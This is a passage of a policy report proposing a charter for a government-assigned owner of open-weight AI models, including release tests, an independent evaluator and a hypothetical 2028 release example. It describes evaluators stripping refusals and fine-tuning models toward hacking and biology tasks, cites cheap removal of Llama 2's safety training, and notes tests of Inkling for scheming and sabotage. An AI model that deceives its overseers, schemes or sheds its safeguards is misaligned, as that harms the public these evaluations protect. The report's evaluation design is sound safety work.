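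American national laboratories have more specialised data. Arcee AI wants the messy parts of scientific work, such as partial runs, compiler errors and failures, because ordinary tests leave them out. A model trained on these may get better at fixing a stalled simulation. It would learn much less that is useful to a bank or a hospital, so the owner of a general-purpose model would still have to buy or collect other data.

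Licensed data can also conflict with openness. Contributors to the Energy Department's model keep ownership of their material and set the terms for its use. Publishers that sell books for training would presumably object if the model's owner posted the text online. The data that improves an owner's model could therefore prevent the complete release of weights, data and code that the ATOM Project prefers.

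### Learning from closed models

Distillation could reduce the need for all three inputs. A developer first trains its own base model. It then gives a stronger model, the teacher, a large set of tasks, discards the bad answers and trains the base model, the student, to imitate the rest. The student learns from finished solutions that the teacher's developer may have spent a great deal to make possible.

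American developers can train their models on the outputs of Chinese open models but not on those of the leading American closed ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Inkling. Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base model independently, then began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The terms of GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their outputs. Sequoia argues that American builders therefore depend on China both for the models they adapt and for the models that generate their training data.

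That Chinese route may also become harder to use. Kan and colleagues note that open licences are getting more restrictive. For example, a company that makes over $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to serve Kimi K3.

Hedlin proposed that closed companies sell distillation rights, and Sequoia Capital describes how such sales might work:

- only verified companies from Western and allied countries could buy access;
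- the teacher could be an older model, so that students trailed the frontier;
- the licence would cover named capabilities and could exclude sensitive biological and cyber skills;
- the seller would meter and audit the buyer's use.

The firm suggests that if no voluntary market developed, the government could eventually make access a condition of major federal AI contracts. An assigned owner might be a better buyer than a start-up because it could pay more and accept strict audits.

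Closed companies would still have good reasons to refuse. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual sales and an open student would take 5% of its customers. The company would lose $500 million a year, so it would want at least that much for the licence. A student that stayed private might take only 0.5% of its customers, a loss of $50 million a year. Sequoia's plan allows both kinds of student, and a closed company free to choose would probably sell to buyers who keep their students private. An owner of open models would have to outbid those buyers or rely on the federal contract condition.

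Published weights would also weaken the restriction on who can learn from the teacher. A Chinese laboratory could download the American student and train on its outputs, gaining some of the capability it was forbidden to take from the teacher. Delaying publication would make that capability less valuable, but it would also make the student less useful to Americans.

The delay also limits how close to the frontier a follower can stay. Suppose a company allows distillation from a model six months after launch, and the owner needs three months to train and test its student. Even if the student matches its teacher, it will be nine months behind when it is released. If the owner releases a new student every six months, the lag grows from nine to 15 months before each replacement and averages 12. With no waiting period, it would average six.

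An owner that relied only on distilling another developer's model could never lead in the skills it copied, because the teacher model must have them first. It might overtake the teacher in narrower fields, such as materials science, by training further on problems the teacher's developer had neglected. It would need its own researchers and chips to do this, and would also need them if the seller refused to renew the licence. Distillation is therefore a cheaper way to catch up, but it is risky to depend on it entirely.

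### Genesis-Science-1

The Energy Department's first open model is the closest American test of what public support can produce. Arcee plans to build it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model based on the next generation of its Trinity family. It would be roughly two and a half times as large as Arcee's largest earlier model, the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, but little more than a third the size of Kimi K3. The department is relying on Arcee's record of speed, since the company worked up to Trinity Large in six months through a series of increasingly large training runs.

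The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training in "scientific workbenches" that imitate a researcher's working conditions. One might contain an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting logs. The model has to plan the work, run approved tools in a sealed environment, recover when they fail and write a report. Scientists then judge whether the result is sound and reproducible. People also approve any decision about safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

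This is a sensible test for a scientific assistant, and harder to prepare for than a public one with fixed answers. But it won't show how far the model trails the best closed models unless they do the same work. The department has set no target for that gap, but it could measure it cheaply by running two or three closed models on the workbenches and publishing the results.

Arcee AI has promised to release the weights, a technical report and demonstrations before the end of 2026. As of early December, neither the weights nor any scores appeared to be public. A delay of a few months would be normal for a model this large, but so far Genesis-Science-1 is evidence of the government's intentions and not of its ability to deliver.

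### Reflection AI

Reflection AI, the department's other open-model partner, has already published something, but it had not released a frontier open model when it made its May agreement with the national laboratories. The agreement lets the laboratories customise the company's models with their own data. Axios reports that the company will use the department's computing power as the models are deployed across Genesis projects. The company would be the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 laboratories. It also has a Pentagon deal for classified work and a South Korean partnership to build a "sovereign AI cloud".

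Reflection unveiled its first open model, Beam, on 5 October, a year after raising $2 billion. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported by 16 October that the company had published the weights and its methods for the later stages of training. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) mentions deals with several federal agencies and billion-dollar agreements for computing power. A new public laboratory would probably need at least as much time, and similar sums, to produce its first model.

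The target reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rough idea of the lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and in British hacking tests it matched closed models four to seven months older. If Beam only equalled GLM-5.2 four months after that release, it would match closed models that were eight to eleven months old. Beam may do better or worse, since GLM-5.2 is only its target.

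### Public programmes in Switzerland and South Korea

Public institutions can train a model and publish all of it. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium used public supercomputers to build the national model, Apertus, then released its weights, training data and code. Few private developers have released as much. But Apertus was evidently not among the 16 notable releases that Mozilla checked for training data, so a complete release doesn't by itself make a model widely noticed.

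South Korea set a more ambitious goal and has measured its progress. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a contest to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It picked five teams from 15 applicants that August, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate one about every six months until two remained. The total budget was about $350 million, which Kan and colleagues call "a rounding error" compared with what American laboratories spend.

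The first round ended in January 2026 with two teams eliminated instead of one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). NC AI finished last. The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Naver replied that it could replace them at any time. Officials had not made clear what teams could borrow, and decided only after the submissions that every component had to be trained from scratch. The rule served the goal of independence but excluded one of the country's most experienced developers. Motif then won a supplementary contest for the empty place.

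All four teams published their models in July 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison below uses Claude Opus, the highest-scoring closed model at the time, which scored 63 points according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

| Team | Index score | Share of the top closed score | Second-round result |
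|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

No team came near the 95% target. Money Today says that meeting it would have required more than 57 points, or about 60 if measured against Claude Opus. The ministry eliminated the team that came closest.

The scoring explains how that happened. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's index score of 47 earned it 11.75 points, and its ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) reports that Motif received 24.6 points for benchmarks, 27.1 from experts and 14.1 from users. This was 2.1 points above average on benchmarks, but 1.7 below average with experts and 3.5 below with users.

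Kan and colleagues find the result baffling. The experts graded vague criteria such as "development strategy", and users knew which company had made each model, which may have favoured well-known companies. The ministry's defence deserves some weight, because a model can do well on tests and still be awkward to use. The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis whether Motif had tuned its model to the index, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation. But if the aim is to stay near the frontier, a contest shouldn't let usability scores eliminate the most capable model. An assigned owner could license that model and pay another team to make it easier to use.

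### South Korea's second attempt

The ministry is continuing the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, but no longer expects it to reach the frontier. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate programme with 4.7 trillion won of public money, about ten times the contest's budget. Of that, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Companies would have to match the public investment. An opposition lawmaker quoted in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) put the total at 16 trillion won, or almost $12 billion. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the government plans to invite applications in December, once parliament passes the budget, and to choose the recipients around February.

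Officials now accept the ATOM Project's argument for concentration. They asked companies and experts whether giving each competing team more chips would close the gap, and the common answer was that the country had to pool its resources. In the interview *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, called equalling the richest American companies unrealistic and said the programme could instead aim to rival China's best open models.

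This goal may be almost the same as the contest's, though it sounds much lower. In September Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. If the closed leader still scored 63, the best open model scored 60, or 95% as much. South Korea has increased its spending about tenfold to reach roughly the target it had just missed.

The frontier will also have moved by the time the new chips arrive. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University as saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi wants the government to define its goal first. Another academic, Lee Seong-yeob, doubts that anyone will use the contest's models if the frontier programme succeeds.

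The ministry's switch from grants to shares raises a further problem for openness, because a government that owns shares in a model developer has a reason to prefer sales over free downloads. The ministry made the switch partly to avoid accusations of favouring particular companies and partly so that the public could share the profits. The contest required teams to publish their models. For the new programme, officials have named Chinese open models as the standard to match, but that does not commit them to publishing the weights.

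### What lag each route could sustain

The estimates below assume a new model every six months, so the average lag is three months longer than the lag at release. They also assume that each supplier meets its stated aim. The distillation row uses the six-month waiting period and three months of training from the earlier example.

| Route | Measured so far | Still a promise | Average lag if the promise holds |
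|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from American open developers | Reflection has published Beam | Beam matches GLM-5.2; Genesis-Science-1 appears | 11 to 14 months |
| Low-cost national contest | Best model at 75% of the top closed score | 95% of the top closed score | No reliable estimate in months |
| Concentrated programme on South Korea's scale | Nothing yet | A model that rivals China's best open ones | 7 to 9 months |
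| Licensed distillation | No agreement announced | Access after a fixed delay | 12 months |

The range for American developers is based only on tests of hacking. The range for a concentrated programme is based on how far the best open models trail closed ones in general capability, which is four to six months. This second range is probably optimistic, because South Korea would have to match developers that already have experienced teams and will keep improving.

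An American owner that started now should therefore expect to be about a year behind, and further behind if it released models only once a year. With several billion dollars and frequent releases, it might reduce the gap to eight or nine months. No public programme's results so far support a promise to match the best closed models.

A model a year behind the frontier would still have users. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) points to Western companies and governments that don't want Chinese models or can't use them. For an agency that needs to sort documents on its own servers, such a model may be good enough. A security team would find it much less useful, because attackers can download a better Chinese model for free.

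## What the owner's charter would have to say: release tests, dates and accountability

The owner's charter, the law that sets out its duties and powers, would have to settle most of the argument about who may publish a model before the model exists. An owner whose models trail the frontier by about a year can't hold back a finished one while officials argue, and it can't recall the weights after release.

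The draft charter below is hypothetical, including its dates and numbers. It borrows from American nuclear regulation, the *Recommendations* chapter of NTIA's 2024 study of open weights, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which federal agencies use to decide whether to reveal software flaws they have found. Rules marked "New" are invented for this example.

| Clause | Draft rule | Where the idea comes from |
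|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Publish a general-purpose open-weight model every 1 April and 1 October | Scheduled releases: Manhattan Institute. The dates are new |
| Signature | The head of the owner signs every decision to publish or withhold | New |
| Release criteria | Six months ahead, officials fix the assumed attacker, the models for comparison and the largest permitted increase in danger | Zhang and NTIA. The numerical limit is new |
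| Independent evaluation | A separate agency tests the final weights for 30 days and can veto publication | The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Dated decision | On the set date, the owner publishes either the weights or a refusal | New |
| Refusal | It names the danger and sets another decision within 90 days | Repeat reviews: the process for software flaws. The public explanation is new |
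| Appeal and override | A panel can correct testing errors; only the president can override a veto, in writing | New |
| After release | Two years of fixes, further tests and public incident reports | Continuing oversight: Third Way, a think tank. The details are new |
| Missed date | A hearing in Congress, and reserve money to buy a model elsewhere | New |

### The duty and the signature

The mandate has to be specific enough that people can tell when the owner has failed to meet it. The Action Plan's phrase, "leading open models", is too vague. A usable mandate would set release dates, require a licence that allows commercial use, and limit how far the models can lag behind the best closed ones at release, as measured by private tests. The limit has to be realistic, because if Congress demanded a lag of two months and the owner could only manage nine, the owner would fail every time and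 the limit would become meaningless.

One person should sign off on the release, because members of a committee can blame one another. That person also needs control of the weights. If a company such as Arcee trains the model, its contract should require it to deliver the finished weights to the owner before testing starts and forbid it from publishing them. Otherwise the company could publish the weights before the owner has made a decision.

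The owner would sign off that the model is useful and ready, and the evaluator would certify that it is not too dangerous. Congress could then question the owner about a late or useless model, and the evaluator about a dangerous one that passed.

### How a marginal-risk test would run

The evaluator has to find out how much the model would add to what an attacker can already do, which depends on the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this profile down before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before they see a trial's results. Otherwise, a tester who got a worrying result could dismiss it by deciding afterwards that the attacker would never have had so much money.

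The evaluator then lists what this attacker could use instead, including open models, closed services and search engines. The list needs a cutoff date, because new models can appear during the tests, as two did while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss.

The evaluator then removes the model's refusals and trains it further for dangerous tasks, within the attacker's assumed budget. OpenAI's researchers did not put the same effort into the strongest comparison models, but the evaluator should, because otherwise the test will exaggerate what the new model adds.

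The last step is to compare the scores with the limit, but a small test can be too imprecise for this. Suppose the limit is an increase of five percentage points. On 200 tasks, the comparison model succeeds at 40% and the new model at 46%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, so nobody can tell whether the new model is over the limit.

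The charter has to say whether a model passes when its test results are inconclusive. If a model passes unless the tests prove it is over the limit, almost any model will pass a small test. If it passes only when the whole interval is below the limit, a model exactly as capable as the comparison model can fail. If both models succeeded on 40% of tasks, the evaluator would have to test each on about 740 tasks for the new model to pass under this stricter rule. The stricter rule suits open weights better because a mistaken release is permanent, but Congress would have to pay for tests large enough to make it fair.

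Thinking Machines ran much of this procedure on Inkling in 2026. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also considered whether Inkling was so easy to customise or use that it would spread existing dangers. That is worth checking separately because a model that is only as good at hacking as its rivals can still enable more people to hack if it runs on a laptop.

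The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add "material risk", but it gave no figure for "material" and was judging its own product. The draft charter would require a figure set in advance and an assessor other than the company.

Evaluators can also compare a model with existing ones when they can't judge its risk in absolute terms. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An owner a year behind the frontier would reach that level of general ability in early 2027, so its first models might raise the same doubt. An evaluator could still establish that such a model added little to what people could already download, although this would not show that the model was safe.

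The charter also needs a second limit, measured from a fixed starting point, because small increases add up. Suppose each release may add up to five points over the best existing open model, but no release may exceed the 2027 level by more than 15. If each release added three points, all would stay within the first limit, but the sixth, at 18 points, would exceed the second. If foreign developers had already published models at that level, blocking the sixth release would prevent little harm, and officials might reasonably raise the limit, but they would have to do so openly and give reasons.

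### Evidence gathered before the model exists

Officials need to know which dangers to look for before a 30-day test begins. Under NTIA's proposed cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting, they would keep a file on each danger, listing warning signs, a threshold for each sign and possible responses. The agency admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many risks.

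Closed models are among the best warning signs, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA calls the interval the "policymaking runway". For an owner, it is roughly the time by which its own models trail the best closed ones. If they trail by 12 months, the evaluator can study today's best closed models and have about a year to prepare tests for the owner's version. Other developers' open models will probably gain those abilities sooner, so the open models available for comparison will also have changed by then.

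A model's size is a poor substitute for this evidence. NTIA points out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. If the charter exempted small models from evaluation, capable models would soon be able to skip it too.

NTIA's *Appendix* contains a worked example about weapons. It asks how much expertise a person would need to build one with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get, then matches each combination to possible responses. Four of the 16 combinations show the pattern:

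| Least expert person the model enables | Source of materials | Options for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Heavily regulated supplier | Restrict the models |
| Holder of a specialised master's degree | Heavily regulated supplier | Do nothing |
| Holder of a specialised master's degree | Specialist supplier with no legal restrictions | Restrict the models or the materials |
| Holder of a specialised doctorate | Local shop or internet | Restrict the materials, or control the fine-tuning of closed models |

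The agency offers the grid only to show how such a decision might work. Its most useful feature for an owner is that the right response may be to change something other than the weights. If a model fails because a material is too easy to buy, tighter rules for suppliers might let the owner publish the model a few months later. An owner who refuses release should therefore state which change outside the model would alter the result.

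### Choices between publishing and refusing

Tiered access is an option for a model that is too dangerous to publish but too useful to withhold entirely. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems into three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Models for research and business might require registration or monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would stay private. A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest one applies.

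If officials read "at or near the frontier" broadly, the owner's job would be close to impossible. The autonomy criterion is also hard to apply to open weights. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority moves towards the top tier, but a user can give almost any capable open model tools and a long task, so autonomy depends partly on what people build around the weights.

Toh and Jain make a stronger point about testing. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and conclude that evaluators can learn little about altered copies by testing the published version. This is a good objection to testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests. It is weaker against tests that use hostile fine-tuning to estimate what altered copies could do, though those estimates may be too low if someone finds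 a better method or spends more than the testers assumed.

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download restricted models through programmes like those that control access to UK Biobank's medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without seeing the weights. An owner could use both methods for a model that failed its test. The owner should still have to count the result as a refusal and set another date, or restricted access could become permanent. Weights downloaded by a hundred researchers can also leak, so downloads wouldn't suit the most dangerous models.

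The owner could also publish a smaller, related model, like the "analog" models that *Position* proposes. If the full model failed its release tests, users would still get the smaller one on the promised date, provided it passed the same tests. Releasing the smaller model shouldn't satisfy the mandate by itself, since an owner could then publish small models indefinitely instead of the full one.

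### Why the owner should not judge its own model

A body that must release the weights by a fixed date and also judge the release tests has a reason to interpret a doubtful result generously as the deadline approaches. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed it to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing the weapons programme. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over civilian safety, describes the three functions as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

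During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that the commission's rules on reactor safety, radiation, plant siting and the environment were too lax. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it, and Congress abolished the commission.

Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, record that the Atomic Energy Commission's work passed to the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which both opened on 19 January 1975. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The department, the most practical candidate to own open models, therefore descends from the side of the old commission that Congress separated from regulation. If it certified its own models, it would repeat the arrangement that failed, so another body, such as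 CAISI at the Commerce Department, should evaluate them.

Giving a separate evaluator a veto would remove the worst conflict but create others. The evaluator would have more to fear from approving a harmful model than from delaying a safe one. The draft charter therefore limits the evaluator to measuring the added danger and applying the limit, without deciding whether the model's benefits justify that danger. NTIA says that thresholds should take full account of benefits. A separate public process could weigh those benefits months earlier, before anyone knew which model would be affected.

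Political pressure can also return. In Executive Order 14300, the White House (2025) told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that a year later the NRC had renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months and approved construction of TerraPower's Natrium plant. People who thought the regulator too slow can call this a success, but the order also shows that a president can put an independent regulator under heavy time pressure half a century after Congress created it. A law could protect an AI evaluator's veto and give its head a fixed term, but it couldn't stop a later Congress from cutting the evaluator's budget.

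The order's way of enforcing deadlines is worth copying. It caps the hourly fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can recover, so the regulator loses money when it is late. The deadline is paused only if the applicant fails to do its part. A fixed fee for each model would put similar pressure on an AI evaluator without allowing an untested model to be released.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release their models anyway. The rule would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time.

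Under the draft, the evaluator's silence never counts as approval. If the evaluator is late, its head must explain the delay to Congress, and the owner isn't at fault for missing the release date. Treating silence as approval can be justified for a private company, which might otherwise lose its market while hostile officials stall. A public owner has less need of that protection, because a two-week delay leaves the public with a slightly older model.

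Testing capacity should be easier to provide for one owner submitting two models a year than for the whole industry. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. The evaluator would still need skilled staff, chips for hostile fine-tuning, and access to the training data and earlier versions of the model, because its developers will know things that outsiders don't.

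### Dates, and the price of a 30-day review

Suppose a model is *L* months behind the best closed models on the day of its release, and the owner replaces it every *T* months. If the frontier advances steadily, the lag grows from *L* to *L* + *T* before the next release, so its average is:

*L* + *T*/2

An owner that releases a model every six months can keep the average lag to four months only if each model is at most one month behind at release. With releases every three months, each model can be up to 2.5 months behind. If models are already four or more months behind at release, no schedule can bring the average down to four months. An owner that starts seven months behind and publishes once a year averages 13 months, and could cut that to ten by publishing twice a year.

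The 30-day federal review of closed models adds time and complexity to every major release, according to Forkast. If a finished model must wait for a review of that length, *L* and the average both rise by about one month.

| Months behind at release, before review | Months between releases | Average lag without review | Average lag with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
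| 7 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The month of review matters more to an owner close to the frontier. It lengthens the average lag by 25% in the first row and by 8% in the last, where the owner is already a year behind. An owner in the first row could bring its average lag back to four months by publishing every four months instead of every six, which means producing three models a year instead of two.

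The loss would be larger if the owner's engineers couldn't start on the next model until the review ended, because *T* would also grow by a month and the average would grow by a month and a half. The loss would be smaller if the evaluator tested a nearly finished version while the engineers completed the final one. The evaluator would still have to check the final weights, because late training can change what a model can do. If that check took ten days, the review would add only a third of a month.

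Delay also deprives the public of benefits, worth $40 million for a one-month delay in the earlier timing example. If the review has a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping a harmful release, it is worth that delay when the release would have caused more than $4 billion in harm. A model that might help start a pandemic is far more likely to cause that much harm than one that writes marketing copy, which is a reason to give models with little dangerous ability a shorter review.

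### What the procedure for software flaws teaches

The US government already has a procedure for choosing between openness and secrecy. When one of its agencies finds a "zero-day", a software flaw the maker doesn't know about, the agency can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. Agencies with an interest in attack or defence make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* lists the CIA, the NSA, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State among the process's members.

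| | Software flaws | Draft charter for models |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agencies, by vote if they disagree | The owner's head, subject to the evaluator's veto |
| Default | Disclose, unless there is an overriding government interest | Publish, if the model passes |
| Time for review | One business day to notify agencies, five days for them to respond | 30 days of tests |
| Time to act | Seven business days after a decision to disclose | The set release date |
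| If the answer is no | Review again each year | Decide again within 90 days |
| Public explanation | None | Published with the refusal |

Repeat reviews seem to matter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so agencies had previously kept about a quarter of the disclosed flaws secret.

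The process has also failed in ways that a charter for models could avoid. Zero Day reports that agencies didn't follow it properly between 2010 and 2013, when the NSA was mostly reviewing its own discoveries. Flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement are exempt, as are some from foreign governments. Nobody on the board represents the public. Most of the process is policy rather than law, so an administration can change it. The government has claimed to disclose over 90% of the flaws it reviews, but the 2023 report leaves out how many it kept, so outsiders can't check that figure.

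An owner's charter should be a statute, cover every model the owner finishes, and require the owner to publish the number of refusals as well as releases. It should let intelligence agencies give evidence but not vote on releases, because a model that is good at finding flaws would be valuable to the NSA as long as nobody else had it.

A presumption of openness is safer for software flaws than for models. Once the government discloses a flaw, the maker can repair it, and the danger usually falls. A published model is available to attackers as well as defenders, and no repair reaches every copy. The owner should therefore have to pass a test before the presumption applies. A yearly review would also be far too slow, since a model withheld for a year may no longer be worth publishing.

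Both procedures would apply whenever the evaluator tested a model's hacking skills, because a good model would find real zero-days during the tests. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complains that the June executive order covers how to measure flaws found by AI but not how to get them to defenders. Under the existing process, agencies might vote to keep some of those flaws secret, which would be reckless if the government was about to publish a model that could find them again. The charter should require the evaluator to report every flaw found in testing to the software's maker, leaving time to fix it before the weights are released.

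### Appeals and overrides

An owner that disagrees with a veto may have found a mistake, such as a faulty test or a comparison model that the evaluator overlooked. The draft gives the owner seven days to appeal to a panel of outside specialists, who can order a test to be corrected or repeated. The panel can't approve a model on the grounds that its benefits justify the danger, since that would reopen debate over the limit whenever someone disliked the result.

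Only the president could override a veto on those wider grounds, after giving Congress ten days' notice and written reasons. The notice matters because Congress can't reverse a release afterwards. The president could also delay the release of a model that had passed its tests by up to 60 days if new intelligence showed a danger the tests had missed. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* warns that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models reach the market. A signed override wouldn't prevent that, but it would show who was responsible.

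### After a release, and after a missed date

Third Way wants oversight of frontier models to continue after launch. The owner can't switch off open weights once they are released, but it can repeat its tests as new fine-tuning methods appear, warn hosting sites about dangerous altered copies, and publish corrected versions. It should also support each model for two years, so that users such as hospitals don't have to move to every new release.

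The owner should also track misuse, corrections and adoption. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether its limits were too strict or too loose. The intelligence agencies, for example, can't say how many of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 were ever patched, because they don't collect that information.

The consequence of a missed date should depend on the cause. A refusal published on time meets the deadline, because the duty is to decide by the date. If the evaluator is late, its head is accountable for the delay. If the owner has no finished model, or has one and publishes neither the weights nor a refusal, the owner's head must appear before Congress within 30 days. The draft also sets aside a fifth of the budget for each release, which the owner must spend on buying a suitable model from another developer if its own doesn't appear. Two refusals in a row also require this purchase, so that the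 owner can't keep submitting models it expects to fail. The draft doesn't penalize the owner by cutting its budget, because that would only delay the next model.

The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability for severe harm to back up private developers' other duties. Liability would be a weaker check on an owner assigned by government, because American law generally shields the federal government from damages claims over officials' policy judgments. Congress could create a compensation fund, but losing their jobs would affect the people in charge more than a payment from the Treasury would.

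### One model from test to release

Suppose the owner publishes a model every six months, and each is usually nine months behind the frontier at release, including the time for review. The owner's average lag is then 12 months. Its next model, Juniper, is due on 1 October 2028.

On 1 April, officials publish the attacker profiles and the limit of five points in each field, but keep the questions secret. The owner delivers the final weights on 17 August. The evaluator removes Juniper's refusals, trains it for hacking and biology, and does the same to the best open models. Each field has 2,000 tasks.

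| Field | Best existing open model | Juniper | Difference, with 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40% | 41% | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Pass |
| Biology | 30% | 38% | 8 points (5.1 to 10.9) | Fail |

The evaluator vetoes the release on 16 September. The owner appeals because the comparison list left out a foreign model published before the closing date. The panel agrees and orders a new comparison. The foreign model scores 32% in biology, which reduces the difference to six points, with an interval of about three to nine. Juniper still fails because the whole interval has to be below five points.

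On 1 October, the promised date, the owner's head signs a refusal to release the model. The head names biology as the problem, without giving details that would help an attacker, and promises another decision by 30 December. The owner also publishes a small model from the same family that passed every test, so users still get something new that day.

The engineers trace the result to specialised research papers added late in training. They retrain the model without the papers, starting from a version saved before they were added. Thinking Machines cites early evidence that filtering out such documents can reduce dangerous abilities and leave others intact, but warns that a capable model may infer what the filter removed. The evaluator therefore repeats the hostile training on the new version. The new version scores 31% in biology, one point below the foreign model, with an interval for the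 difference of −4 to 2 points. It passes the hacking test again, and the owner publishes it on 30 December.

This calculation assumes that the repair leaves Juniper's general ability unchanged. The previous model is nine months behind when it appears in April and 18 months behind by the end of December. Juniper then replaces it, starting 12 months behind and falling to 15 months behind by the following April. The average lag over the year is 13.5 months instead of 12. It would have been 15 months if the owner had given up on Juniper and waited for its next model in April.

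In February 2029, a university team finds a better way to fine-tune Juniper and raises its biology score by seven points. The evaluator has to tell Congress why its tests missed the method and has to try the method on the comparison models, which may improve just as much. If they improve less, Juniper added more danger than the limit allowed, and the owner has to warn hosting sites and laboratory suppliers, even though it published the model on time and followed the rules.
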